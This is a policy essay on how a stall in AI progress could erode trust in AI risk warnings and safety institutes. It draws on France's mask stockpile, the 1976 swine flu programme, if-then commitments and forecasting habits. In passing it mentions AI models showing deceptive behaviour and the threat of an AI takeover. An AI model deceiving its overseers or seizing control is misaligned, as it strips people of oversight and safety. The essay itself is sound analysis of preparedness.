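Sara Jacobs gives the first reason in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Her co-sponsor Don Beyer also cited a "growing chorus of warnings from experts". Those warnings would help the bill less if the experts had been wrong about dates. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the third bill responds directly to a July 2026 statement signed by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies.

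Even within the SAFE AI Act, some provisions would be easier to weaken than others. Developers' liability for harm their models do to other people would matter as long as anyone used the models. The power to limit how fast capabilities grow would have no use during a stall, so a legislator looking for something to trade away would probably start there. It is also the power that advocates would most want if progress resumed. A partial rollback, in which Congress keeps the rules about present harm and drops the ones about future systems, is therefore more believable than the choice in "AI Disappoints" between agreeing on regulation and losing interest in it.

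### Testing a rollback scene

A scene in which rules get weaker should answer four questions. Who does it? By what legal route? When? And why?

"After the stall, Europe abandoned its AI safety laws" answers none of these four questions, whereas the following invented scenario answers them all. In October 2029 the European Commission proposes to suspend fines for developers of general-purpose models until formal standards exist. The Parliament and the member states agree in May 2030. The commissioner responsible says publicly that European companies need relief, but privately tells colleagues that she no longer believes the people who warned her about 2027.

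The motive needs the most care, because the EU delayed part of the same Act in 2026 over concerns about competitiveness and missing standards, while AI was advancing quickly. Without the commissioner's private remark, the 2030 suspension would look much like that delay. If the writer wants lost credibility to be the cause, the scene should also include someone who would have blocked the suspension in 2026 but now votes for it, and show which failed warning changed that person's mind.

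## Judging whether new warnings would be heeded if progress resumed

Suppose AI progress stalls for five years, AI risk advocates lose much of their standing, and then a company builds a model far better than any before it. Leicht's account of a plateau suggests that officials would neither believe a new warning nor have the means to act on it. The winter of 2025–26 suggests otherwise, since impressive new models ended a perceived stall within about six months.

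Both could happen at once, because remobilising would require advocates to win back attention, trust in particular speakers, money, skilled staff and law, and some of these return much faster than others. France is a well-documented example. It prepared heavily for one pandemic, decided it had prepared too much, and then faced a far worse one.

### How France lost its masks

In 2005 a deadly bird flu, H5N1, was spreading out of Asia, and the World Health Organization asked governments to prepare for a pandemic. France set out to stockpile a billion surgical masks, mainly for the sick and their families, and a billion of the more protective FFP2 masks for people exposed to the virus at work. By 2009 it had about 1.7 billion masks, according to the Senate inquiry by Deroche, Jomier and Vermeillet (2020), *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête*.

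The pandemic that arrived in 2009 was a different flu, H1N1, and much milder than experts had feared. The French government had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine because scientists then expected most people to need two injections, according to the Assemblée nationale (the lower house of parliament). The government later cancelled 50 million of those doses. Only 5.36 million people were vaccinated, and Le Quotidien du Médecin's *En chiffres* put the cost of the campaign at about €668 million. Members of parliament called the campaign "a public health failure", according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Propositions pour renforcer le rôle des médecins*.

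The pandemic happened, and it killed more than 300 people in France, according to Milon (2010) in *Rapport de la commission d'enquête sur le rôle des firmes pharmaceutiques*. The warnings were therefore not strictly a false alarm, though they overstated the pandemic's severity. But Milon also found that the arguments afterwards had cast doubt on the experts' credibility, so the political effect was much the same as that of a false alarm.

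The health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, became a target of jokes and accusations. She later told MPs the attacks were so violent and unjust that she could understand if some of her successors had been afraid and had concluded that doing too much was riskier than doing too little (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de Mme Roselyne Bachelot*, 2020).

By the end of 2019 France had about 100 million usable masks. Sources disagree about how many it had before. Bachelot said she had left 2.2 billion, while the government's answers in the Assemblée nationale's *Nombre de masques dits chirurgicaux* and *Nombre de masques dits FFP2* add up to 1.2 billion at the end of 2009. By either figure, the stock had fallen by more than 90%.

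### How much the ridicule explains

Several people who were in office at the time believe, roughly, that France threw away its masks because a minister had been mocked for being careful. Didier Houssin, the senior health official in 2009, told the National Assembly's inquiry that the criticism had played "a major role" in weakening France's preparations, according to Borowczyk and Ciotti (2020), *Rapport d'information*. Xavier Bertrand, who took over as health minister in 2010, recalled a feeling that the government had done too much and that it was time to save money.

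Houssin and Bachelot had run the campaign, so they had a motive to blame its critics. Francis Delon is a slightly better witness, because he headed the government's defence and security secretariat and was not responsible for the vaccines. He too thought ministers had learned that a politician risked less by doing too little than by doing too much.

The masks themselves tell a more complicated story. The table divides up the loss of about 1.6 billion, mostly using the Senate inquiry's figures.

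| Masks lost between 2009 and 2019 | Number | How France lost them | Could the ridicule explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFP2 masks | About 700 million | They expired, and the government stopped ordering more | Partly |
| Surgical masks bought in the mid-2000s | 613 million | The state wrote them off after tests in 2018 and ordered few replacements | Weakly |
| Other surgical masks | About 290 million | Most had left the stock by the end of 2009 | Hardly at all |

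The FFP2 masks lasted only three to five years, so the stock would disappear unless somebody kept buying. In 2012 officials postponed new orders until 2014. They still had about 500 million masks, and people had used only 48 million of the 180 million handed out during the 2009 pandemic. Postponing was a sensible response to that experience, regardless of what the newspapers had said about Bachelot, but the orders never resumed.

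A change of policy then gave officials a reason not to resume them. In 2013 Delon's secretariat published guidance that employers should decide whether to stock masks for their workers. The health ministry took this to include hospitals and doctors' surgeries, a reading that Borowczyk and Ciotti call completely wrong. Most of those employers said nobody had told them, and nobody checked whether they had bought any masks.

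Government fear explains what happened to the surgical masks even less well. The stock stayed between 730 and 760 million until 2018, eight years after the row. Marisol Touraine, the health minister from 2012 to 2017, said she had refused to replace it with a small "buffer" and a promise of rapid deliveries. In 2018 most batches of the older masks failed a laboratory test against a standard introduced in 2014. The head of the health directorate ordered only 50 million replacements, though an expert report that year had recommended a stock of a billion.

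Deroche and colleagues found no real basis for that decision except saving money, and concluded that the minister knew nothing of the shortage until January 2020. If so, she can't have let the masks go for fear of ridicule, although the lesson of 2009 may have influenced her officials. François Bourdillon, who ran the public health agency at the time, suspected another cause. In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L'ex-patron de Santé publique France déplore que des décideurs n'aient pas cru*, he says some of those involved didn't really believe masks were useful for the general public.

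Budget figures can also make a backlash look larger than it was. According to the Sénat's *L'EPRUS*, subsidies to the agency that managed the stockpile fell by 97 per cent, from €791.2 million in 2009 to €25.8 million in 2015. But 2009 was the year of the vaccine orders, and cancelling half of them left the agency with large reserves, which it drew on for years. A fairer comparison is with 2008, before the pandemic, when the subsidy was €115.4 million. The cut from that level was still deep, at about 78 per cent, but the amount the agency could spend fell by less, since its planned budget for 2015 was €42.2 million.

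France held pandemic exercises in 2005, 2006, 2008, 2009 and 2013, then stopped, partly because terrorism became the main concern from 2015. Defence reviews in 2013 and 2017 still warned of a new pandemic. On this evidence, the ridicule made it easier to neglect the stock, but expiry dates, savings and misread guidance could have depleted it even without the ridicule.

### What happened when the danger returned

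According to Deroche and colleagues, France's health ministry mobilised early after the first reports of COVID-19, though other parts of government were slower to join in. The ministry ordered 1.1 million FFP2 masks at the end of January 2020 and another 28.4 million on 7 February. These orders were too small for the pandemic that officials already thought likely, and memories of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic may have contributed to that caution.

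From March the state ordered about four billion masks and paid up to 30 times the normal price. Health workers still went without proper protection for weeks, and the shortage lasted until late April or early May. Money was much less of a problem, since the public health agency received €4.8 billion on top of the €151 million it had expected from the national health insurance system that year.

France believed in the danger again within weeks and found the money soon afterwards, but no amount of money could quickly replace the preparation it had lost. This is much better evidence that institutions would be unready for renewed AI progress than that they would disbelieve the warnings. A safety institute's equivalent of the masks would be its trained testers, its tests and its access to unreleased models. Like the masks, these can lose their value while still appearing on an official list.

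By March 2020, COVID-19 was killing people in hospitals across Europe, which made the threat hard to deny. But a better AI model might frighten only people who understood what it could do.

### A false alarm that led to a plan

The American swine flu vaccination programme of 1976 was a response to a false alarm. That January, a new flu infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. Experts feared a pandemic, and the government decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 45 million people had the vaccine within ten weeks that autumn, according to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). The virus never spread beyond the base. In December officials halted the programme because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder.

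Newspapers called it a fiasco, and the new administration dismissed David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC) and later co-author of that account. But the government kept preparing, and within two years it had its first national pandemic plan (Iskander, Strikas and colleagues, 2013, *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*). Officials wanted to improve on the confused response they had seen, and another flu strain had reappeared abroad in late 1977.

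Funding was harder to sustain. A federal programme planned to buy 8 to 9 million doses of seasonal flu vaccine but bought only 3.4 million in its first year and 2.4 million in its second, and budget constraints ended it after 1980. Large sums for pandemic preparation arrived only after bird flu returned in 2003, and states eventually received $550 million. A small group of specialists had kept revising the plans for most of those 27 years, so there were plans to fund when the money came.

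This case is more encouraging for advocates as a group than for their leaders. Sencer lost his job, but other people carried on the work. Edwin Kilbourne, a virologist who had publicly warned of a pandemic in February 1976, was still defending his advice decades later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. The false alarm may still have done harm, since nobody knows how much the government would have spent without it.

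### What kept nuclear and climate warnings alive

Campaigners have warned about nuclear war since the 1940s and about climate change for more than three decades. There has been no nuclear war since 1945, and the worst climate forecasts have not come true, yet governments still take both dangers seriously. Perhaps AI safety advocates could survive a stall too.

Public attention to both movements rose and fell. Protest against nuclear weapons grew in the late 1950s, faded after the 1963 treaty banning atmospheric tests, and returned in the early 1980s, when about a million people marched in New York. It shrank again after the Cold War. American concern about climate change fell after the 2008 financial crisis and took years to recover. In both cases attention returned because of visible changes, such as new missiles in Europe or a run of extreme weather.

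Between these peaks, the underlying danger remained easy to demonstrate. People knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and nuclear weapons still existed. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the atmosphere continuously since 1958, and it has kept rising even when few people were protesting. Heatwaves and floods also showed people, on a smaller scale, what the forecasts described.

Permanent institutions helped too. Governments review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty about every five years, and the UN's climate panel has produced regular assessments since 1990. Diplomats and scientists therefore had jobs that continued when the public lost interest. Most of the central warnings also weren't tied to a date. For example, the passing of another year doesn't disprove the claim that nuclear weapons could destroy civilisation.

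A scaling stall would remove the most important of these supports. During its worst years, the climate movement could still point to measurements that kept rising, whereas AI risk advocates would have to explain why measured capabilities were flat. The nuclear comparison works better for misuse, because models that can already break into computer networks would still exist, as the missiles did. It works badly for an AI takeover, because there has been no past disaster comparable to Hiroshima and a takeover depends on systems that nobody would yet have built.

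People remember these two movements because they lasted. In the late 1960s, prominent writers warned that population growth would cause mass famine within a decade or so. Famines on that scale didn't come, and the movement behind the warnings never regained its influence. A fair test would need a list of movements chosen before anyone knew which would survive.

### How fast each part could recover

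Attention could return first. Many people changed their minds quickly when new models came out in early 2026, after a six-month stall. The reaction might be slower after a much longer stall, but a model that did something startling in public would still be news the same day.

Emergency money can follow a warning within a few months. In 2009 French ministers requested an €879 million advance for vaccines and supplies on 8 July, eleven weeks after the World Health Organization's first alert. Ordinary budgets are slower: NIST was preparing its budget request about 16 months before the financial year began, so permanent funding might take up to two years.

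New institutions need time even when they have money. France passed a law creating its stockpile agency in March 2007. The agency's director resigned in the summer of 2008, it moved into its permanent offices in early 2009, and it received its licence to handle medicines that March. It was still far from fully operational when H1N1 appeared a few weeks later. Britain was faster with AI. The government announced a £100 million taskforce in April 2023, turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, and published the institute's first test results in May 2024, 13 months after the announcement. But the institute was hiring when public interest was intense and many people in the field wanted the work.

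Laws vary most in how long they take. California's SB 53 took effect about a year after it was introduced in January 2025, while the EU's AI Act took more than five years to go from first proposal to enforcement against general-purpose models. An obvious emergency can make lawmaking much faster. The French Senate was debating an emergency COVID-19 law two days after the country's first lockdown began.

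Trust in particular speakers may be the slowest to recover, and it might never return. The students in LeClerc's experiment didn't regain their trust when the forecasts improved. Bachelot did recover her reputation, but only after ten years and the arrival of a pandemic. She rejoined the government as culture minister days after her testimony in July 2020. Remobilisation doesn't always have to wait for this trust to return. If an official tester reports that a model has become dangerous, a minister can act on the report without inviting the old advocates back.

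The invented timeline below assumes that a company openly releases a much better model in month 0. It compares a country whose safety institute kept a small testing team with one that closed its institute during the stall.

| Month | A testing team survived | The institute closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The release makes headlines | The release makes headlines |
| 2 | The team tells ministers which dangers are new | Ministers have the company's own tests and conflicting outside advice |
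| 3 | Emergency money lets the team start hiring | The government announces a new institute |
| 8 | The larger team tests a rival's model | The new institute has a director and its first staff |
| 13 | A narrow law takes effect, based on the team's tests | A similar law takes effect, and the institute publishes its first results |
| 24 | The institute has permanent funding | The new institute has permanent funding |
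| 60 or later | A broad law like the EU's becomes enforceable | A broad law like the EU's becomes enforceable |

The early months matter most if the technology spreads quickly. In "Decentralised Mayhem", a rival needs four months to build its own version of the breakthrough. After four months, a government that started with no testers would still be looking for a director to lead its testing.

### What would decide the outcome

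The effect of a stall's length is easy to underestimate, because preparations can look healthy for years before they collapse. France's national stock held about 1.1 billion masks at the end of 2013. At the end of 2016 it held more than 700 million surgical masks, many of them of doubtful quality, and at most 76 million FFP2 masks. By 2020, when COVID-19 arrived, it held 100 million usable masks in total. Similarly, most AI testers might still be in their jobs after a two-year stall, but after six years their contracts could have ended, their contacts could have left the companies, and the ministers who hired them could be out of office.

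Keeping even a small capacity can be worth far more than it costs. In March 1976 the drug companies had just finished making the next season's flu vaccine and still had the roosters that fertilised the eggs they grew it in. They normally slaughtered the roosters at that point, and without them they couldn't have resumed production for several months. For an AI safety institute, the equivalent might be ten people who know how to test a dangerous model and a working agreement that gives them access to it.

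It also matters whether the public can see the restart. A company might keep its new model to itself for months, using it for research or because it feared a public reaction. Let h be the number of months the model stays hidden, r the number the government then needs to respond, and d the number from the breakthrough until the danger becomes serious. The response comes in time only if

h + r < d

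Suppose the danger becomes serious after 15 months. A government with a surviving team needs 3 months to respond, and a government that must build a new one needs 13.

| | Public from the start | Hidden for 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Testing team survived | Ready in month 3 | Ready in month 11 |
| Institute closed | Ready in month 13 | Ready in month 21, too late |

With these invented numbers, a government could still respond in time if it lost its testers or learned of the breakthrough late, but not if both happened. If d were shorter and the danger became serious after 10 months, even a government that had kept its testers would be too late when the model was hidden.

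Lost credibility would do the most damage in the hidden case, when the new model is still inside a company. The first warning might then come from an employee or an outside advocate with little evidence to show. An official who remembered the failed forecasts of the 2020s could ignore that person for months, and those months would count towards h. When anyone can try the new model, people can judge it for themselves, and the reputation of whoever warned them first matters less. A scenario writer who wants the cry-wolf effect to be decisive should therefore have progress resume in secret, after the institute that could have checked the claim has closed.

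## Limiting the loss of credibility in advance

Advocates and governments would have to take most precautions before a stall began. A forecaster who adds a range or a condition to a prediction after progress stops will seem to be making excuses, and a minister will struggle to get long-term funding for testers when there is nothing new to test. AI is still advancing fast as of December 2026, so there is time to prepare, though some of the precautions would make today's warnings less forceful.

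### Ranges and headlines

The simplest precaution is to give a probability and a range of dates instead of a single year. Experiments with weather forecasts suggest that people trust probabilities somewhat more than unqualified advice. But a range in the text helps little when the title contains a date. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, explained in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that readers should treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that he expected events to move more slowly in about four cases out of five, but far more people saw the title than read this explanation. The team kept the date partly because "it would be annoying to change".

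Listeners can also misread a probability estimate. Valentine, a writer on LessWrong, thinks most people hear a 10 per cent chance of doom either as a promise that it won't happen or as a guarantee that it will. An advocate could reduce the confusion by naming a precaution that a risk of that size justifies, such as an extra month of testing before a release. The audience would then have a specific proposal to accept or reject, but the warning would sound less dramatic.

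Forecasters can state their assumptions too. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project made its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as technically feasible, much as Christiano did with his 50 per cent. The team also publicly compares its scenario, *AI 2027*, with events. By August 2026 it judged that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. It admitted that China had not brought its AI companies together as the scenario described, and that one survey showed no rise in public attention to AI. Publishing such misses gives critics easy quotations, but it also builds a record on smaller questions that others can check.

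### Warnings tied to what AI can do

A conditional warning is tied to a capability instead of a year, so it can stay true however long AI progress stalls. A company or government can turn such a warning into a promise, known as an if-then commitment. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment primer by Holden Karnofsky, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if they aren't ready.

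Karnofsky's main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The "tripwire", the capability that triggers the commitment, is the ability to advise a malicious novice so well that the novice has a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests defining a novice as someone with a college education but no deep expertise, with perhaps $50,000 and six months, and a substantial chance as one above 10 per cent. A developer whose model crosses the tripwire may release it only if determined users would reliably fail to get such advice. It must also protect the model's parameters from theft by terrorists. A developer that can't do both should not even store the model.

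Nobody can run that experiment for real. Testers can ask volunteers to attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, which is slow and expensive, or give the model written questions, which is cheap. The questions are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire, but a model that passes isn't necessarily close. Developers can allow for this by adding safeguards when tests suggest the tripwire is near, without waiting for proof that a model has crossed it.

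Karnofsky wanted a compromise between people who expect the capability soon and people who doubt it will ever arrive. Safeguards would come soon if the capability did, and little beyond testing would need funding if it never arrived. This would also work well in a stall, because a commitment whose condition is never met is not a false alarm, but someone would have to keep funding the tests. The Carnegie Endowment primer also concedes that tests can probably never completely rule out a dangerous capability, and that if-then commitments are a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents.

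Other critics think the conditions come too late. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* would extend the idea to governments, and one reader asked whether that meant a "race to the brink" in the hope of stopping there. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines the conditions someone might have written in 2020, such as pausing development if AI showed deceptive behaviour. It argues that models have since met or nearly met all of them, yet companies have not paused. If people repeatedly see conditions met without a response, they may take the next one less seriously.

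### A promise its maker could rewrite

Anthropic's experience shows how such a promise can fail without a stall. In September 2023 it became the first company to publish a policy of this kind, and 11 others followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI. Anthropic had committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that a pause would let less careful rivals take the lead. It also said the old policy had given it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

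Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular reports on risk. Williams and Freund preferred an honest revision to a promise it would not have kept, but they note that some people now trust its commitments less. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky's explanation of the change, one critic objected that a company has not committed to anything "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Karnofsky answered that he had always expected such policies to work mainly by leading to regulation. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between February and July.

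A legislature could make a condition harder to abandon by writing it into law and having a safety institute run the tests. The main drawback is rigidity. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many of the tests then in use could look badly designed within a year or two, and a legislature would take longer than a company to replace them. Transformer describes a more flexible proposal from a group of researchers, in which governments would prepare a blueprint matching possible conditions to possible responses. Officials who were still interested could use a stall to write one.

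### Deciding in advance when to reconsider

In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) asked the AI risk community around LessWrong to agree on a date for questioning its own alarm. He wrote in June 2025 that if the situation in January 2028 "feels basically like it does today", people should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. He compared this to a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell if a share falls to a set price.

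Valentine accepted that AI posed a real problem but suspected that emotional distress was adding to the alarm. If so, the danger would seem more urgent every year without ever arriving. He had no evidence for this explanation and said it might be wrong. He also foresaw that if the predictions in *AI 2027* failed, its supporters could excuse the failure by saying that publication had changed the outcome, so he asked what they would expect to see if it had.

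The comments produced several objections:

- Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, thought 2028 was far too early. Most people he knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the likeliest period, so about 80 per cent of recorded predictions would still be open. Valentine admitted that he had not known this.
- Another commenter suggested 2032 or 2034, because growth in computing power would probably slow around 2030.
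- Some thought people should choose review dates to match their own forecasts.
- Others said that a quiet 2028 would be evidence about when superintelligence might arrive, but not about how dangerous it would be.
- One recommended the reverse order, with most people relaxing now and working harder as the danger approached.

The most useful reply listed observations that would make its author more optimistic. They included AI progress requiring even more computing power than the trend suggested, and algorithms improving slowly even though programmers everywhere were using capable AI. Such signs are more informative about the danger than a date is. But an advocate who publishes them must either retreat in public or look dishonest if they appear.

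Valentine's test would not detect a stall that began in 2027, because models have already improved so much since June 2025 that January 2028 could hardly feel the same as June 2025 did, even if progress stopped now. A new test would need a more recent and more precise baseline, such as the best benchmark scores of December 2026.

His suspicion about rising alarm is harder to dismiss, since the warnings of November 2026 were more urgent than those of a year earlier. But the AI Futures Project pushed its dates back in 2025 before bringing them forward in 2026, which would be surprising if its members' alarm only ever grew. Lifland and colleagues also based their latest change on METR's estimates.

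### Two bad responses to a missed forecast

In late 2025 Yarrow Bouchard wrote *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, an essay for effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good with limited money and supports much of the work on AI risk. Bouchard asked them to save the essay until a crash and then rethink their belief that AGI is near. Bouchard feared two other responses.

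One way to excuse a failed forecast is to reinterpret it as correct or "essentially correct", as the futurist Ray Kurzweil has done. After an AI crash, advocates might claim that capabilities had been on track until safety measures held them back. The other way is to postpone the date each time it passes, as Elon Musk did with his yearly predictions that Tesla's cars would soon drive themselves. Bouchard accepted that one postponement could be reasonable and saw no clear point at which the habit becomes an error. After repeated postponements, a forecaster should at least re-examine the basic arguments.

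Some forecasts imply from the start that the predicted date will move back for as long as the event doesn't happen. If an event has a constant 10 per cent chance of happening each year, the date by which it is more likely than not to have happened is always about six and a half years away, so each year without the event moves that date back by a year. A forecaster who assumes a constant chance should say so at the outset. Even then, a long run of years without the event should make the forecaster doubt the 10 per cent estimate.

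Bouchard cited a survey in which 76 per cent of AI experts thought current approaches were unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A commenter replied that many of those experts might still put the chance at 10 per cent, which would be "more than enough" to justify the movement's efforts. At the time, AI safety involved only a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year.

Others pointed out that the survey had not asked for percentages and that the money could have gone to nuclear disarmament. Some proposals made in the name of AI safety could also do harm, for instance by encouraging an arms race with China, and a pause might delay useful medical research if the danger never came. The original commenter answered that a comparison of expected benefits already includes what the money could have done elsewhere. This answers the objection about nuclear disarmament but not the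 one about harmful proposals. A 10 per cent chance can justify a great deal of research and testing, but a policy that does harm if there is no danger needs a stronger case.

The technical half of Bouchard's essay claimed that AGI was "not even close" and that generative AI could do little of practical value for businesses. Both claims are hard to defend after the new models of 2026. The essay's advice about bad responses doesn't depend on them, and it applies to sceptics as well, since those who predict every year that AI is about to stall also keep postponing their predicted date.

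### Rewriting one warning

An advocate might warn, "By 2028 AI will help terrorists build bioweapons, so governments must act now." If progress stalled and no attack came, critics would call this a false alarm, and the advocate could reply that AI had given some terrorist some help. Six changes would make the warning fairer and easier to check.

1. **Name the effect.** Replace "help" with a claim that the best AI models will at least double the share of untrained people who can complete the hardest laboratory steps.
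2. **Name the test.** A trial gives at least 500 people harmless tasks of similar difficulty, half of them with AI and half with only the internet.
3. **Add a probability.** The author sees a 70 per cent chance that such a trial will find this effect by the end of 2028.
4. **Allow for a stall.** The author gives 80 per cent if models keep improving and 40 per cent if they stall in 2027, and thinks a stall has a 25 per cent chance. The total is 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70 per cent.
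5. **Attach an action.** If the trial finds the effect, developers must stop publishing the parameters of such models. Until then, the government only has to pay for a trial each year.
6. **Say what would change the author's mind.** If two trials find no advantage, the author will lower the estimate below 20 per cent and announce it.

Even if progress stalled, the author could still be right, because the models of 2026 might already be good enough. If the trial found no effect, critics would judge the author on the 40 per cent forecast and, separately, on the belief that a stall was unlikely. Under the updating rule, if someone without special knowledge would have said 20 per cent, a miss on the 40 per cent forecast would lower an observer's confidence in the author from 50 to 43 per cent, while a miss on a plain 70 per cent forecast would lower it to 27 per cent.

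The new warning is far too long for a headline, and nobody can check whether it was right unless someone pays for the trials. The author could still open with one short sentence that a newspaper could print without changing its meaning: "There is a 70 per cent chance that by 2028 AI will make the hardest laboratory work much easier for amateurs."

### Institutes built to outlast a stall

Work on present harms such as hacking and fraud would help a safety institute survive a stall, but it could gradually displace research on loss of control. A government could guard against this by reserving a fixed share of the institute's budget, perhaps a quarter, for future dangers, though ministers would then have to defend spending on a threat that voters couldn't see.

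An institute can also avoid depending on any one forecast. In the discussion of Anthropic's policy, a METR staff member described METR's strategy as continually working out how dangerous current and near-future systems are, while being "boring and neutral and straightforward". If political interest rises later, METR hopes to guide it towards a better-informed response. An institute that took this approach could report a stall honestly without undermining its reason to exist, though being boring would probably make it harder to attract money and attention.

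Funding also needs to outlast the ministers who approve it. A British parliament lasts at most five years, so a ten-year grant would run past at least one general election. Guaranteeing a small testing team £10 million a year would cost £100 million over the decade, less than two years of the AI Security Institute's planned core budget. Parliament could set aside more money, to be released if tests found a specified jump in capability. A later government could still cancel the arrangement, but it would have to do so openly.

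The drawback is that ministers would also find it harder to close a team that had become useless. A reserve fund would give the institute a financial reason to find danger, the opposite of the incentive Anthropic described. Someone outside the institute should therefore confirm any such finding before the money is released.

### Warning too loudly or too quietly

The main objection to this caution is that it could fail when it matters most, if dangerous AI is only a year or two away. Governments would then have to act before the evidence is complete. They are more likely to respond to a vivid date than to a range, and they may treat a 10 per cent chance as zero. Conditional proposals give them a reason to wait, and by the time a test shows that a model has crossed a tripwire, there may be no time to write a law or train testers. If the danger is far away, advocates will have years to repair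 their reputations. On this view, they should speak as if time is short, because that is when speaking can make the most difference.

Habryka made part of this argument in reply to Valentine. He thought it reasonable to focus on short timelines because they require action now, but he expected many people to conclude that advocates had confidently predicted an early date. If that prediction proved wrong, he expected conflict and "unfortunate social accounting". Another commenter replied that alarming forecasts spread because they are exciting, so they are unlikely to get the amount of attention that a sensible strategy would give them. A commenter on Bouchard's essay wanted advocates to return to emphasising their uncertainty, but worried that modesty might weaken them when it mattered.

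A warning can be both precise and urgent. Christiano gave probabilities in November 2026 and, as Mowshowitz reports, also called for a pause until AI alignment and security were in much better shape. Advocates therefore have at least three options. They can warn loudly and name a date, warn quietly with heavy hedging, or warn urgently with probabilities and conditions. The invented numbers below illustrate the harm each option would do, counting lost credibility if AI progress stalls and lost preparation if it advances quickly.

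| Warning | Harm in a stall | Harm in a fast advance | Average if a stall is 10% likely | If 50% likely | If 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud and dated | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 9.5 |
| Urgent and conditional | 3 | 5 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Quiet and hedged | 0 | 30 | 27.0 | 15.0 | 1.5 |

With these numbers, the loud warning does the least harm on average if the chance of a stall is below about 42 per cent, the urgent conditional warning if it is between about 42 and 89 per cent, and the quiet warning if it is higher. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts would therefore have good reason to choose the loud warning, while someone who thinks a stall is as likely as not should prefer the urgent conditional one.

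The weakest assumption is that a loud warning would prevent 30 more units of harm than a quiet one if AI advances fast, because this requires governments to respond to the loud warning and ignore the quiet one. If the difference were only 3 units, a quiet warning would be better whenever the chance of a stall was above 23 per cent. Advocates who want to justify a warning that gives a date therefore need evidence that it changes what governments do, as well as evidence that the danger is near.

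How forcefully advocates should warn about AI risk also depends on who they are. A campaign group can risk its reputation more than a safety institute can, because the institute needs people to believe its test results after a stall. But a campaigner whose forceful warnings prove wrong may damage the institute's credibility too, because many listeners won't distinguish between them. Individual advocates bear only part of this damage, so they will tend to warn more forcefully than is best for AI safety as a whole.
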